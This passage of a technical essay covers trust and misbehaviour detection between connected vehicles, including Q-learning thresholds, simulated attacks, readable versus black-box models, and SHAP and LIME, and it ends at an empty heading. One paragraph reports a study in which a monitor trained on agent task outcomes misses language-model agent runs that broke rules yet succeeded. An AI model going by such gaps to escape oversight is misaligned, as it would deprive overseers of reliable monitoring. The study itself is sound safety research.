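An autoencoder can extract features from such data. It is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them as closely as it can. Suppose the input is two position coordinates, speed and heading from 20 successive messages, or 80 numbers, which the network compresses into eight. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt messages, so the eight numbers come to hold whatever helps most with rebuilding. One might roughly follow how sharply the car is turning, while another might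 be a mixture that has no name. At this stage, the network is given no information about which messages are false. A false position only a few metres from the true one may change the messages so little that the compressed numbers barely change.

Voon and colleagues describe a system by Sontakke and Chopade (2025) that uses an autoencoder to extract features of vehicles' behaviour. A second network processes the sequence of features forwards and backwards and produces a trust score, which the system compares with a threshold. Voon and colleagues report that the system performs strongly against existing methods. An investigator can recover the score and the threshold, but the features behind the score have no definitions to look up. The system still uses two hand-picked quantities, signal strength and the distance between vehicles, to decide how to route messages.

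Designers can also use a network built for sequences. *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* (2024) adapts BERT, a network designed for text, and trains it on logs of honest messages and five kinds of attack.

Even these models depend on people's earlier choices. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) presents a detector that does not rely on "predefined conditions" such as an honest majority or a fixed threshold, but people selected the six message fields it receives and generated the labels it learns from. If designers left the sender's temporary identity among the inputs, a network might do well in tests by memorising which cars in the data were attackers, which would be useless on any other road.

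### Learning when to change the threshold

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually chooses the actions with the highest rewards more often. Five of the seven reinforcement-learning systems that Voon and colleagues list use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation.

*An Adaptive Trust Threshold Based on Q-Learning* (2025) combines four kinds of trust by formula: a vehicle's own experience, its neighbours' recommendations, the trustee's role, and scores broadcast by roadside units. Q-learning adjusts the trust threshold, not what counts as evidence. As Voon and colleagues describe it, each vehicle raises or lowers its own threshold according to its current error level and trust state.

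A simplified example shows how this works. Vehicle A has recently rejected too many true messages, and its table gives the action "lower the threshold" a value of 0.4 in that situation. A lowers the threshold, makes a correct decision and receives a reward of 1. The best action in its new situation has a value of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount of 0.9 on future rewards, the new value is

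0.4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.925.

A is now more likely to lower its threshold the next time it rejects too many true messages.

An engineer can read a small table of this kind and see what A would do in each situation. But the threshold keeps changing, so B might pass with a score of 0.62 one day and fail with the same score the next. An investigator therefore needs a record of the threshold at the time of the decision as well as the evidence about B.

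Learning also changes where engineers make a safety judgement. In 5GAA's method, they set the threshold from a risk assessment. With Q-learning, they instead set the rewards, which are as much a hand-written criterion as a weight of 0.4 for familiarity. Through the rewards, they decide how much worse it is to ignore a true warning than to act on a false one. If they penalise the first mistake five times as heavily as the second, A will tend to learn a lower threshold than if they penalise both equally.

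To assign the rewards, someone must find out whether each decision was right. *CARES* (2022) considers vehicles that share video of traffic and accidents ahead. Some vehicles may send false reports to keep other cars off a road they want for themselves. CARES uses Q-learning to adjust both the trust threshold and the weights on different kinds of evidence, and Voon and colleagues report that it performed best and settled fastest among the models compared. On a real road, though, cars that believed a false report would avoid the road, so they would never see that it was clear.

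Some papers also describe systems as learning when their trust criteria are entirely hand-written. *A Trust-Based Malicious RSU Detection Mechanism in Edge-Enabled Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2022) calculates indirect trust between roadside units with what it calls Q-learning. The formula combines a unit's direct trust with the average opinion of the trustee's neighbours, using constants of 0.7 and 0.9 fixed in advance. Unlike standard Q-learning, it has no actions to choose between. The printed version, presumably a misprint, multiplies every term by the old score, and all scores start at zero, so none could ever rise.

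In other systems the learning is real but concerns something other than trust. *Reinforcement Learning Based Neighbour Selection for VANET with Adaptive Trust Management* (2023) uses Q-learning to choose which neighbour should pass on a message, and bases the reward on a trust score from a hand-designed model and on how long the radio link should last. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, train vehicles to merge onto a motorway. A neural network learns when to change lanes and how hard to accelerate, but trust follows a one-line formula:

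new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × outcome,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the other vehicle's behaviour helped the trustor reach its goal and 0 if it did not. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian and so blocks the merge might therefore lose trust. An investigator can see that immediately, because the formula is not learned.

### Where the labels come from

Labels determine what a supervised model learns, whichever parts of it are trained. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labelled data are hard to obtain for vehicles, and recommend semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. This method gets more use out of each label, but it also spreads the effect of any labelling mistake.

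Labels can come from clustering or from an expert's rule. Suppose an expert labels a vehicle malicious whenever its plausibility falls below 0.5, and a neural network trains on those labels with plausibility among its inputs. The network does best by reproducing the rule. If a post-hoc method then attributes a refusal to low plausibility, the explanation is faithful, because plausibility did determine the network's output, but the engineer has only recovered the rule the expert wrote.

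If an expert's rule supplies both the training labels and the test labels, testing does not reveal the rule's mistakes. A network that scores 99% on such a test agrees with the rule 99% of the time, and it will miss careful liars whenever the rule misses them. Voon and colleagues describe a system in which fuzzy logic helps classify vehicles as normal, abnormal or malicious, and a deep network then predicts malicious behaviour. If the network is trained with those categories as labels, an explanation of it would largely be an indirect description of the fuzzy rules.

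The circularity is weaker when the labels depend on information the model does not receive. If an inspector drove to the bend and recorded whether a car had stopped there, a model trained on B's messages and those records could reveal which message patterns went with false warnings. The expert would not have known that in advance.

Human ratings offer some of this independence, because nobody calculated them from the model's inputs. But they record opinions, and they are open to ballot-stuffing and bad-mouthing. Liu, Tredan and Datta let inexperienced buyers borrow what others had learned, and found that errors fell until a buyer consulted about 60 others and then began to rise. They attribute the rise to differences between buyers, such as whether they count a parcel that arrives a day late as a failed transaction. A model trained on pooled ratings, and any explanation of that model, has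 to average over such differences.

An artificial test in the same paper clearly shows the circularity. Liu, Tredan and Datta drew the features of successful transactions from a bell curve centred on 1, and those of unsuccessful ones from a second curve whose distance from the first they chose. Discriminant analysis beat the rival methods except when the two curves were close together. They conclude that the method's success depends on finding features that separate good transactions from bad ones. The test cannot show whether real transactions have such features, because the researchers built the separation into the data.

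### Simulated attackers

Most work on misbehaviour detection needs examples of attacks, and simulation is the easiest way to get them. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public dataset of simulated attacks that others could extend. Before that, researchers could rarely compare detectors because they had no common data. The dataset contains the messages that simulated cars received and a record of which were false, and anyone can rerun the simulation or add new attacks.

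The data come from a traffic simulation of the city of Luxembourg and a simulator of radio communication between cars. The original dataset has five attacks, all involving false positions:

- Constant: the attacker always reports the same position.
- Constant offset: it adds a fixed displacement to its true position.
- Random: it reports a random position.
- Random offset: it adds a random displacement to its true position.
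- Eventual stop: it behaves normally for a while, then keeps repeating one position as if it had stopped.

The best-known successor, VeReMi Extension (2020), added more realistic sensor errors and further attacks, including false speeds, replayed and delayed messages, floods of messages, and phantom vehicles. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* uses 19 types of attack, with 30% of vehicles misbehaving. Its labels come from comparing the values a car transmitted with the true values in the simulator.

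The simulator is a better source of labels than clustering or an expert's rule because it records whether a message was true, which is what A needs to know. But every simulated attacker also follows a scripted rule. A model trained on the constant-offset attack may learn to recognise a fixed displacement. A good explanation of the model would then recover the rule written in the simulator's code, which would be useful only if real attackers lied in the same way.

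Simulated data also misrepresent how common attacks are. For the BERT detector, *Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection in Software-defined VANET using Federated Learning with BERT* resampled VeReMi to 50,000 honest messages and 149,748 false ones, so about three-quarters of the messages were attacks. If a detector caught every false message and wrongly flagged 1% of true ones, about one alarm in 300 would be wrong on this data. On a road where one message in a thousand is false, ten alarms in eleven would be wrong. A threshold that looks safe on the resampled data could therefore make A ignore many true warnings on the road.

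Xu and colleagues observe that most research assumes every vehicle is connected, whereas real traffic will mix connected and ordinary cars for years. Sensor errors in a simulation follow a distribution chosen by its designers, so the simulation includes an error caused by a bag of ice beside a sensor only if someone thought of it. Simulated attackers also do not study the detector and adapt, while a real attacker could download VeReMi and send a kind of false message that it does not contain.

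Real recordings would help, but Voon and colleagues report that privacy concerns and companies' reluctance to share data keep them scarce. They propose better synthetic data instead. This could add variety and more realistic traffic, but people would still have to decide in advance how the attackers behave.

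## Does accuracy require an unreadable model?

The usual case for accepting an opaque trust model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned trust models are more accurate than hand-made criteria.
2. Nobody can read the most accurate learned models.
3. Safety depends on accuracy.
4. Engineers must therefore give up transparency, or restore it afterwards with post-hoc explanations.

Xu and colleagues come close to saying that accuracy requires an unreadable model in a table comparing the two approaches. They write that machine learning "significantly improves accuracy" in computing trust, and list poor interpretability among its difficulties in four places. The table contains no measurements, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

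### Learned models against hand-made criteria

The clearest evidence that learning helps comes from social networks, where both approaches have published scores on the same data. The task in *DGTEN* (2025) is to predict which of four levels of trust one user places in another. Advogato is the software developers' community that Sagar and colleagues also used, and PGP is a network of people who vouch for each other's encryption keys. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 80% of the data available for training.

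| Method | Type | Advogato | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoleTrust | fixed formula | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OpinionWalk | fixed formula | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Matri | older learned model | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| Guardian | neural network | 73.0 | 86.7 |
| TrustGNN | neural network | 74.6 | 87.2 |
| Network proposed in *DGTEN* | neural network | 73.3 | 87.2 |

On PGP, the neural networks beat the better formula by about 20 points, and they still score about 85% when trained on only 40% of the data. Several entries for the older methods are blank in the original comparison, which suggests that their scores come from earlier publications. The set-ups may therefore differ, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

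These results support the first premise for social networks, but they do not show that the winning model had to be unreadable, because the comparison included no readable model trained on the data. Part of the neural networks' lead may come from learning something simple, such as how common each level of trust is, which a readable model could also learn.

Learning also helps less when there is little evidence to learn from. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) studies Bitcoin-OTC, a trading site where the median user has received only two ratings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traders are dishonest, and that honest traders get good ratings 90% of the time and dishonest ones 70% of the time. After two ratings each, 102 dishonest traders and 152 honest ones have at least one bad rating. Flagging everyone with a bad rating catches 51% of the dishonest traders,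 and 40% of the flags are correct. The F1 score, which combines those two percentages, is about 0.45.

No other rule does better with only those two ratings, whether an engineer writes it or a network learns it. Butt calculates a similar ceiling of 0.451 for one class of attack on the real site. Butt's hand-written detector reaches 95% of the ceiling for traders with a median of two ratings, but only 76% for those with a median of 19, so a better method could improve on it more when traders have more ratings. The ceiling applies only to methods that count a trader's own good and bad ratings, so a model that also uses information about who gave the ratings could exceed it.

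Vehicle A's situation at the bend is closer to the case with two ratings or none. A learned model could still help by using the content of B's messages, but researchers would have to show that on vehicle data.

### What a near-perfect score shows

In their survey, Xu and colleagues complain that most research on trust between vehicles uses data from the researchers' own simulations, which makes methods hard to compare. Public trust datasets from social networks do not solve the problem because they lack vehicle positions and speeds. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing learned models with traditional ones on the same dataset, which is necessary to test the first premise.

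Without a simpler method for comparison, a score of 99% may only mean that the test was easy. For example, a hand-written plausibility check can catch a simulated attacker that claims to be moving but always reports the same position. Catching the same attacker with a neural network does not show that the network was needed.

Labels can make a high score even harder to interpret. *MistralBSM* (2024) adapts a language model to detect misbehaviour in simulated vehicle messages. Its dataset labels every message from a misbehaving car as an attack, including any accurate messages the car sends before it starts sending false ones. To get a perfect score, a model would have to flag those accurate messages too, which it could probably do only by picking up some quirk of the simulation.

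The first premise is therefore well supported for social networks and plausible for vehicles, but the vehicle studies mostly have not tested it.

### Learned models that a person can read

Several kinds of trained model are readable. A decision tree, the kind of model Liu, Tredan and Datta tested on auction data, is readable if it is shallow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of six because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree of depth six has at most 64 endpoints, and each decision takes at most six tests. A rule list is simpler still. It is a sequence of "if" statements, and the first one that applies decides the case.

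An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *Unveiling the drivers of the Baryon Cycles with Interpretable Multi-step Machine Learning* (2025), a study of galaxies, uses the standard formula

Y = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where β is a constant and training determines the shape of each curve f. For a yes-or-no decision, a second formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

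score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Y)).

Suppose A uses such a model on B, whose delivery ratio is 0.9, plausibility 0.6 and familiarity 0.3. The constant is 0.5, and the three curves give +0.3, −0.9 and −0.1 at those values. The total is

0.5 + 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.2,

which gives a score of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6, A refuses B, and an engineer can see that plausibility did most of the damage. If the plausibility curve rises to −0.2 at a plausibility of 0.8, B would have passed at that value with a score of 0.62.

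A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves allow a very bad value to count for much more than a mediocre one. One of the weighted sums described earlier gave a score of 0.7 to a car with perfect delivery and familiarity but zero plausibility. Suppose the plausibility curve drops to −3 at zero, while perfect delivery and familiarity contribute only +0.4 and +0.3. The total is then −1.8 and the score is 0.14, so A refuses the car, whose reported positions are all impossible.

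Some additive models also include terms for a few pairs of inputs. For example, a low delivery ratio might be suspicious when B is 50 metres away but normal when B is 500 metres away. Separate curves for distance and delivery ratio cannot express this, so the model can store their combined effect in a two-way table, which an engineer can view as a coloured map.

Designers can also require that better evidence never lowers trust. Suppose that, by chance, most cars with a plausibility between 0.8 and 0.9 in the training data were attackers. An unconstrained trust curve would dip there, and a car could gain trust by becoming slightly less plausible. A monotonic constraint forces the curve to stay level or rise. It can guarantee the same behavior in some models that are too large to read. Engineers still have to decide which inputs to constrain, since more frequent interaction, for instance,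 might indicate either a solid relationship or a flood of fake messages.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for models like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building readable models, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Her reasoning applies to A. If an explanation matched A's network in every case, A could use the explanation as its trust model and discard the network. If the two differ, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and the investigator may not know where.

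*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. Machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where mistakes do little harm. For high-stakes decisions, the paper recommends always trying to build a readable model as accurate as the black box, and it notes that most people never try. Rudin and colleagues later wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets.

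Critics can answer that some problems do require a complex model. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a more complex model can be more accurate when the true relationship is complicated and there are enough well-spread data to learn it. Raw sensor data often meet these conditions. One pixel from A's camera means nothing by itself, so an additive model with a curve for every pixel would be both inaccurate and useless to read. The same problem arises when cars exchange the internal features of a neural network.

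A concept bottleneck makes part of a trust model readable. One network converts raw data into named concepts, such as "the radar confirms the position" or "another car is braking". A simple second model, perhaps an additive one, then makes the trust decision from those concepts alone. An engineer can see which concepts led A to refuse B, and can correct a wrong one to see whether the decision changes. But someone has to label examples of every concept, and the first network is still as hard to read as any other. If it outputs that the radar confirms B's position, the engineer still does not know what in the radar data led to that output.

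Interactions between inputs are another difficulty. Suppose B reports whether it is braking and whether its speed is falling. Each report is unremarkable alone, but a car that claims to brake hard without slowing is suspicious, as is one that slows sharply without braking. Suppose also that half of all cars report braking, half report slowing, and a message is false exactly when its two reports disagree. Then neither report alone helps predict whether the message is false, but the two together determine it.

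Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that many readable methods first rank inputs one at a time and discard the weak ones. Such methods would discard both of B's reports. His method instead measures how much a pair of inputs reveals about the answer beyond what each reveals separately, which is one bit in the braking example. In an artificial test that hid two such pairs among 100 inputs, it achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.960, against 0.881 and 0.870 for two leading black-box methods. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

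Krishnamoorthy built the test to suit his method, so it provides little evidence of how often readable models win. It does show that interactions don't by themselves justify using a black box. In another of his tests, which depended on groups of three inputs, all six models, including the black boxes, did little better than guessing. In the braking example, an engineer who suspects the interaction can also use the much older method of writing a check for whether the two reports agree and giving the model the result as a single input.

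### What the benchmarks show

Krishnamoorthy also compared readable and black-box models on 40 datasets, 24 of them real. LightGBM and XGBoost are black boxes that build many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) also builds trees this way, but each tree can use only one input or one pair of inputs, so the trees for a single input add up to one curve. The comparison also included RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees, and two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML.

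| Model | Readable | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean AUC, all 40 | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | no | 0.9094 | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | no | 0.9079 | 0.9168 | 1,708 |
| EBM | yes | 0.9080 | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| RuleFit | yes | 0.9003 | 0.9118 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | yes | 0.9002 | 0.9105 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | yes | 0.8980 | 0.9048 | 120 |

For practical purposes, the EBM is as accurate as the black boxes. It has about as many parts as LightGBM, but its parts are points on curves and maps that a person can inspect, while LightGBM's are the endpoints of trees that mix many inputs. An auditor who wants a model of about 120 parts must accept an AUC roughly 0.01 lower on the real datasets, which means the model ranks about one more pair in a hundred incorrectly.

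The choice of readable model matters much more than this table suggests. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores on seven datasets. A decision tree scored 0.015 to 0.19 lower than XGBoost. On one dataset, logistic regression, which is close to a plain weighted sum, scored 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974. The paper's own readable neural network scored slightly higher than XGBoost on one dataset and lower on the other six, by at most 0.064.

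Engineers also can't easily know in advance which readable model to choose. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting a quantity, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best fairly consistently. For choosing between two classes, as a trustor must, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Measurable properties of the data, such as size and overlap between classes, did not reliably predict which method would do best. An engineer therefore has to try several, and the methods that optimize most heavily for small models took much longer to train.

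*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate than readable models, but only by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Boosted trees are no longer the strongest black-box baseline. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many other tables. They read the labelled rows of a new table and classify the unlabelled ones without the usual training. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one such model, TabPFN-3, beat a leading boosted-tree method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. A successor ranks first on a 51-dataset benchmark in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still be less accurate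 than the best black box.

Researchers have begun to make these newer models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of one so that each prediction is a weighted average of the labels of known examples. Across 55 datasets, its best version was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. If A used such a model, an investigator could list the past messages that counted most against B. She could not easily explain why those messages were rated as similar to B's, because the model compares lists of 512 learned numbers.

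The second premise is therefore too strong for data made up of named quantities. The most accurate model may well be a black box, but a well-chosen readable model is usually almost as accurate. Most published vehicle trust models take named quantities as inputs, so their designers have little reason not to try a readable model. However, these benchmarks mostly cover subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and the gap may not be as small for vehicle messages.

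### Adding structure to a neural network

A vehicle experiment from August 2026 tested a middle course, in which designers build part of what they know into a network. Islam (2026), in *Trust as a Field*, treats trust as something that varies along a road, like traffic density. The trust at any point is the average trust score of the vehicles, with nearby ones counting more. A vehicle at distance d has a weight of

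e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly its influence fades. If σ is 50 metres, a car at the point itself has a weight of 1 and a car 50 metres away has a weight of 0.61. If their trust scores are 0.2 and 1, trust at that point is (0.2 + 0.61) ÷ 1.61 = 0.50.

Islam simulated a one-kilometre road for 240 seconds, with six fixed roadside units measuring trust, and used two models to estimate trust everywhere else from 1,008 of these measurements. The generic network received only positions and times. The structured model estimated a trust score for each vehicle, used the formula above to combine the scores, and adjusted them until the results matched the measurements.

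The structured model had an average error of 0.022, compared with 0.033 for the generic network. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, their errors were 0.039 and 0.055. The structured model also recovered the diagonal streaks of low trust that untrustworthy cars left as they moved along the road, which the generic network blurred or broke up.

This result is a weak counterexample to the idea that adding understandable structure must reduce accuracy. The structured model also received every vehicle's trajectory, so the extra information may explain its advantage. It used the formula that had generated the data, and on a real road nobody would know whether that formula was right. When creating the data, Islam assumed that every vehicle already had a correct trust score, and the experiment did not test whether either model could tell honest vehicles from dishonest ones. The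 structure is also only partly readable. An investigator could trace low trust on a stretch of road to a particular vehicle, but a neural network produced that vehicle's score.

### When the less accurate model is safer

The third premise, that safety depends on accuracy, is only partly true, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two models each make 10,000 decisions. The first ignores 40 true warnings and acts on 10 false ones, and the second ignores 20 true warnings and acts on 50 false ones. The first model is more accurate, with 50 mistakes to the second's 70. But if ignoring a true warning does five times as much harm as acting on a false one, the first model causes 210 units of harm and the second causes 150.

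Accuracy on a test may also differ from accuracy on the road. Suppose every simulated attacker begins lying 30 seconds after it appears, and a model learns to give any car a lower trust score at that point. An engineer reading an additive model would see a sudden drop in one curve and remove the drop. The test score would fall, but the model would probably work better in real traffic. With a black box, she would keep the higher test score and might never find the fault.

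Accuracy still matters, because a model that rejects many true warnings is dangerous even if it is readable. The choice between two models should depend on how much harm their mistakes are likely to cause on the road, and a difference of half a percentage point on a simulated test is poor evidence of that.

### Limiting a learned score with written rules

Engineers can combine traditional and learned methods in the same decision. Xu and colleagues identify three ways to do this: rules can label data for a learned model, traditional and learned methods can make predictions together, or learning can keep a traditional score up to date. None of these necessarily limits what the learned part can do.

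Hand-written rules can limit the trust scores a network produces. Suppose car A's network gives car B a score of 0.92, but B's reported position has just jumped 40 metres in a tenth of a second. A rule that caps the score at 0.3 after such a jump makes A reject B's messages, whatever the network has learned. Rules can also set a minimum. If B warns of a stopped car and A's own radar detects it, a rule could keep the warning's score at or above 0.7, so that a fault in the network cannot make A ignore it. In both cases, an investigator can fully explain the decision without examining the network.

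Butt applies a cap of this kind to a hand-written score. The detector keeps a running total for each trader, adding 1.10 for a bad rating and subtracting 0.25 for a good one, with a minimum of zero. When the total reaches 3.0, the detector permanently flags the trader and caps its reported trust score at 0.30. Three bad ratings in a row trigger the flag, but two cannot, so the cap never affects a trader with only two ratings. A permanent flag would also keep penalizing a car after its faulty sensor had been repaired.

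Experiments with software agents suggest why rules and learned models work well together. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested 24 files of evidence about computer networks, each with one planted defect. The defects were of four types, including outdated snapshots and observations that later ones contradicted. Two language models, neither near today's best, accepted all 24 files. A small hand-written checker rejected all 24 and accepted all six clean files. But the researchers had written the checker for those four types of defect, and all 24 files passed the system's existing rules, which did not cover them.

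*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares a rule checker with a monitor trained on whether agents' tasks succeeded. Both flagged 131 runs, the checker alone flagged another 207, and the monitor alone flagged another 52. The monitor agreed much better than the checker with the final verdict on each task, as expected from its training. But in 160 runs the agent broke a rule and still succeeded, and training only on outcomes gives a monitor no signal to flag those runs. A comparable case for a car would be acting on an implausible message that happened to be true.

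Adding rules also adds false alarms, since an honest car with a poor GPS signal can fail a plausibility check. The rules limit the learned score only when there is something to test. At the bend, B's warning is physically possible, A's radar cannot reach the spot, and no other car has reported the hazard. No check flags the warning, so whether A brakes depends only on the learned score.

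## Explaining one trust decision by its inputs

Suppose A's trust model is a neural network that nobody can read. It gives B's warning a score of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.6, so A drives on. An investigator who has the network and a record of its inputs can rerun the decision with different inputs and see how the score changes. Post-hoc methods mostly automate such experiments. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to the score. Counterfactual methods search for a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, and surrogate trees approximate the network in a form a person can read.

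### Sharing out the score with SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between this message's score and the average score among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Take a warning with good delivery (D), an implausible position (P) and low familiarity (F). To measure what an input adds, SHAP needs the network's output without that input. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the usual solution is to fill the gap with values from other messages and average the results. Suppose this produces the following outputs:

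| Inputs the network has | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 |
| P | 0.30 |
| F | 0.45 |
| D and P | 0.30 |
| D and F | 0.65 |
| P and F | 0.20 |
| D, P and F | 0.20 |

The effect of an input depends on which others the network already has. Good delivery raises the output by 0.20 when the network has nothing else, but by nothing when it already has the implausible position. SHAP therefore goes through every order in which the inputs could arrive and averages the effects:

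| Order of arrival | Effect of D | Effect of P | Effect of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, P, F | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| D, F, P | +0.20 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| P, D, F | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| P, F, D | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| F, D, P | +0.20 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| F, P, D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| **Average** | **+0.10** | **−0.325** | **−0.075** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to −0.30, which is B's score of 0.20 minus the average score of 0.50.

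The general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the output when the network has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i. For D, the sets are "none", "P", "F" and "P and F", so the share is

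⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.10.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division of its kind with certain desirable properties. For example, the shares always add up to the full difference, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the computation grows quickly, from eight combinations for three inputs to more than a billion for 30, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

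### Reading the shares

Good delivery receives a share of +0.10, although it makes no difference once the network has the position. With or without D, the output is 0.30 for P and 0.20 for P and F together. All of D's credit comes from the orders in which it is added before P. Good delivery therefore did not make up for any of the bad position in this decision, although its positive share might suggest to an engineer that it did.

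The share for P is just as easy to misread. Without P, the network's output is 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so A would have trusted the warning. Subtracting P's share of −0.325 from the score of 0.20 gives only 0.525, which is below the threshold. The two results differ because the share is an average over six orders, and only two of them compare the full message with the message minus P. The 0.65 is the output when the position is unknown. To find out what the output would have been for a plausible position, the investigator has to put one in and rerun the network.

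The shares also depend on the baseline, meaning the messages that supply the average. A weighted sum makes this easy to see, because each share is then the input's weight times the difference between B's value and the baseline average. Take the earlier formula with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gave B a score of 0.69 for a delivery ratio of 0.9, a plausibility of 0.6 and a familiarity of 0.3. Here are its shares against two invented baselines:

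| Baseline | Average D, P, F | Baseline score | Share of D | Share of P | Share of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.845 | −0.025 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| False messages | 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.52 | +0.05 | +0.12 | 0 |

B's plausibility of 0.6 counts against B when the baseline is honest messages and in B's favour when the baseline is false ones. Both answers are correct, so a list of each input's share in the decision means little without the baseline.

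Inputs that carry the same information cause a different problem. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.2 when a car's position jumps and 0.8 otherwise. It also receives the speed implied by the positions, but ignores it. In the data, half of all messages have both a jump and an impossible speed, and the rest have neither. For a message with both, if SHAP fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, the jump gets −0.30 and the speed gets 0. This describes the network correctly, but SHAP has to run the network on messages with a jump and a normal speed, which cannot exist. If SHAP fills in only values consistent with the known inputs, an impossible speed implies a jump, so each input gets −0.15 even though the network never uses the speed.

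### A straight line near the decision

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum close to a single case. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of B's message.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
3. Give a copy more weight the closer it is to the original message.
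4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded scores.
5. Read off the weights as the explanation.

Patel, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity in Internet of Vehicles*, write LIME's objective as choosing the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(x′ᵢ) × L(f(x′ᵢ), g(x′ᵢ)) + Ω(g).

Here x is B's message, x′ᵢ is one of the altered copies, f is the network, and L measures how far g's output is from the network's. The weight πₓ is larger for copies close to x, and Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

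Someone has to decide what counts as close. Suppose the network's score is 0.2 for any plausibility below 0.5 and 0.7 for anything higher, and B's plausibility is 0.2. If LIME tries only values between 0.1 and 0.3, every copy scores 0.2, and plausibility appears not to matter. If it spreads the copies evenly from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, the best-fitting line is

score = 0.075 + 0.75 × plausibility.

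This gives B a score of 0.225, close to the true 0.2, and correctly shows that plausibility matters. But at a threshold of 0.6, the line suggests that B would have needed a plausibility of 0.7, when 0.5 would have been enough.

LIME also creates its copies at random, so a second run may produce a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in this procedure. *Extending XReason* (2025) applied SHAP and LIME twice to the same cases of network traffic. SHAP gave identical results, while LIME's scores and rankings changed every time. Using the same random numbers in each run would make LIME repeatable, but no more accurate.

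SHAP and LIME can agree even when both are unfaithful to the model, and discovering this takes a separate test. Researchers sometimes treat their agreement as reassurance anyway. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of users' sessions on a cloud service and restricts suspicious ones. The three most influential inputs were the same under both methods in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases, which the paper calls strong evidence of consistency. However, it used LIME on these cases because its version of SHAP could not handle the type of model involved, so the two sets of explanations may describe different models.

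### What would have reversed the decision

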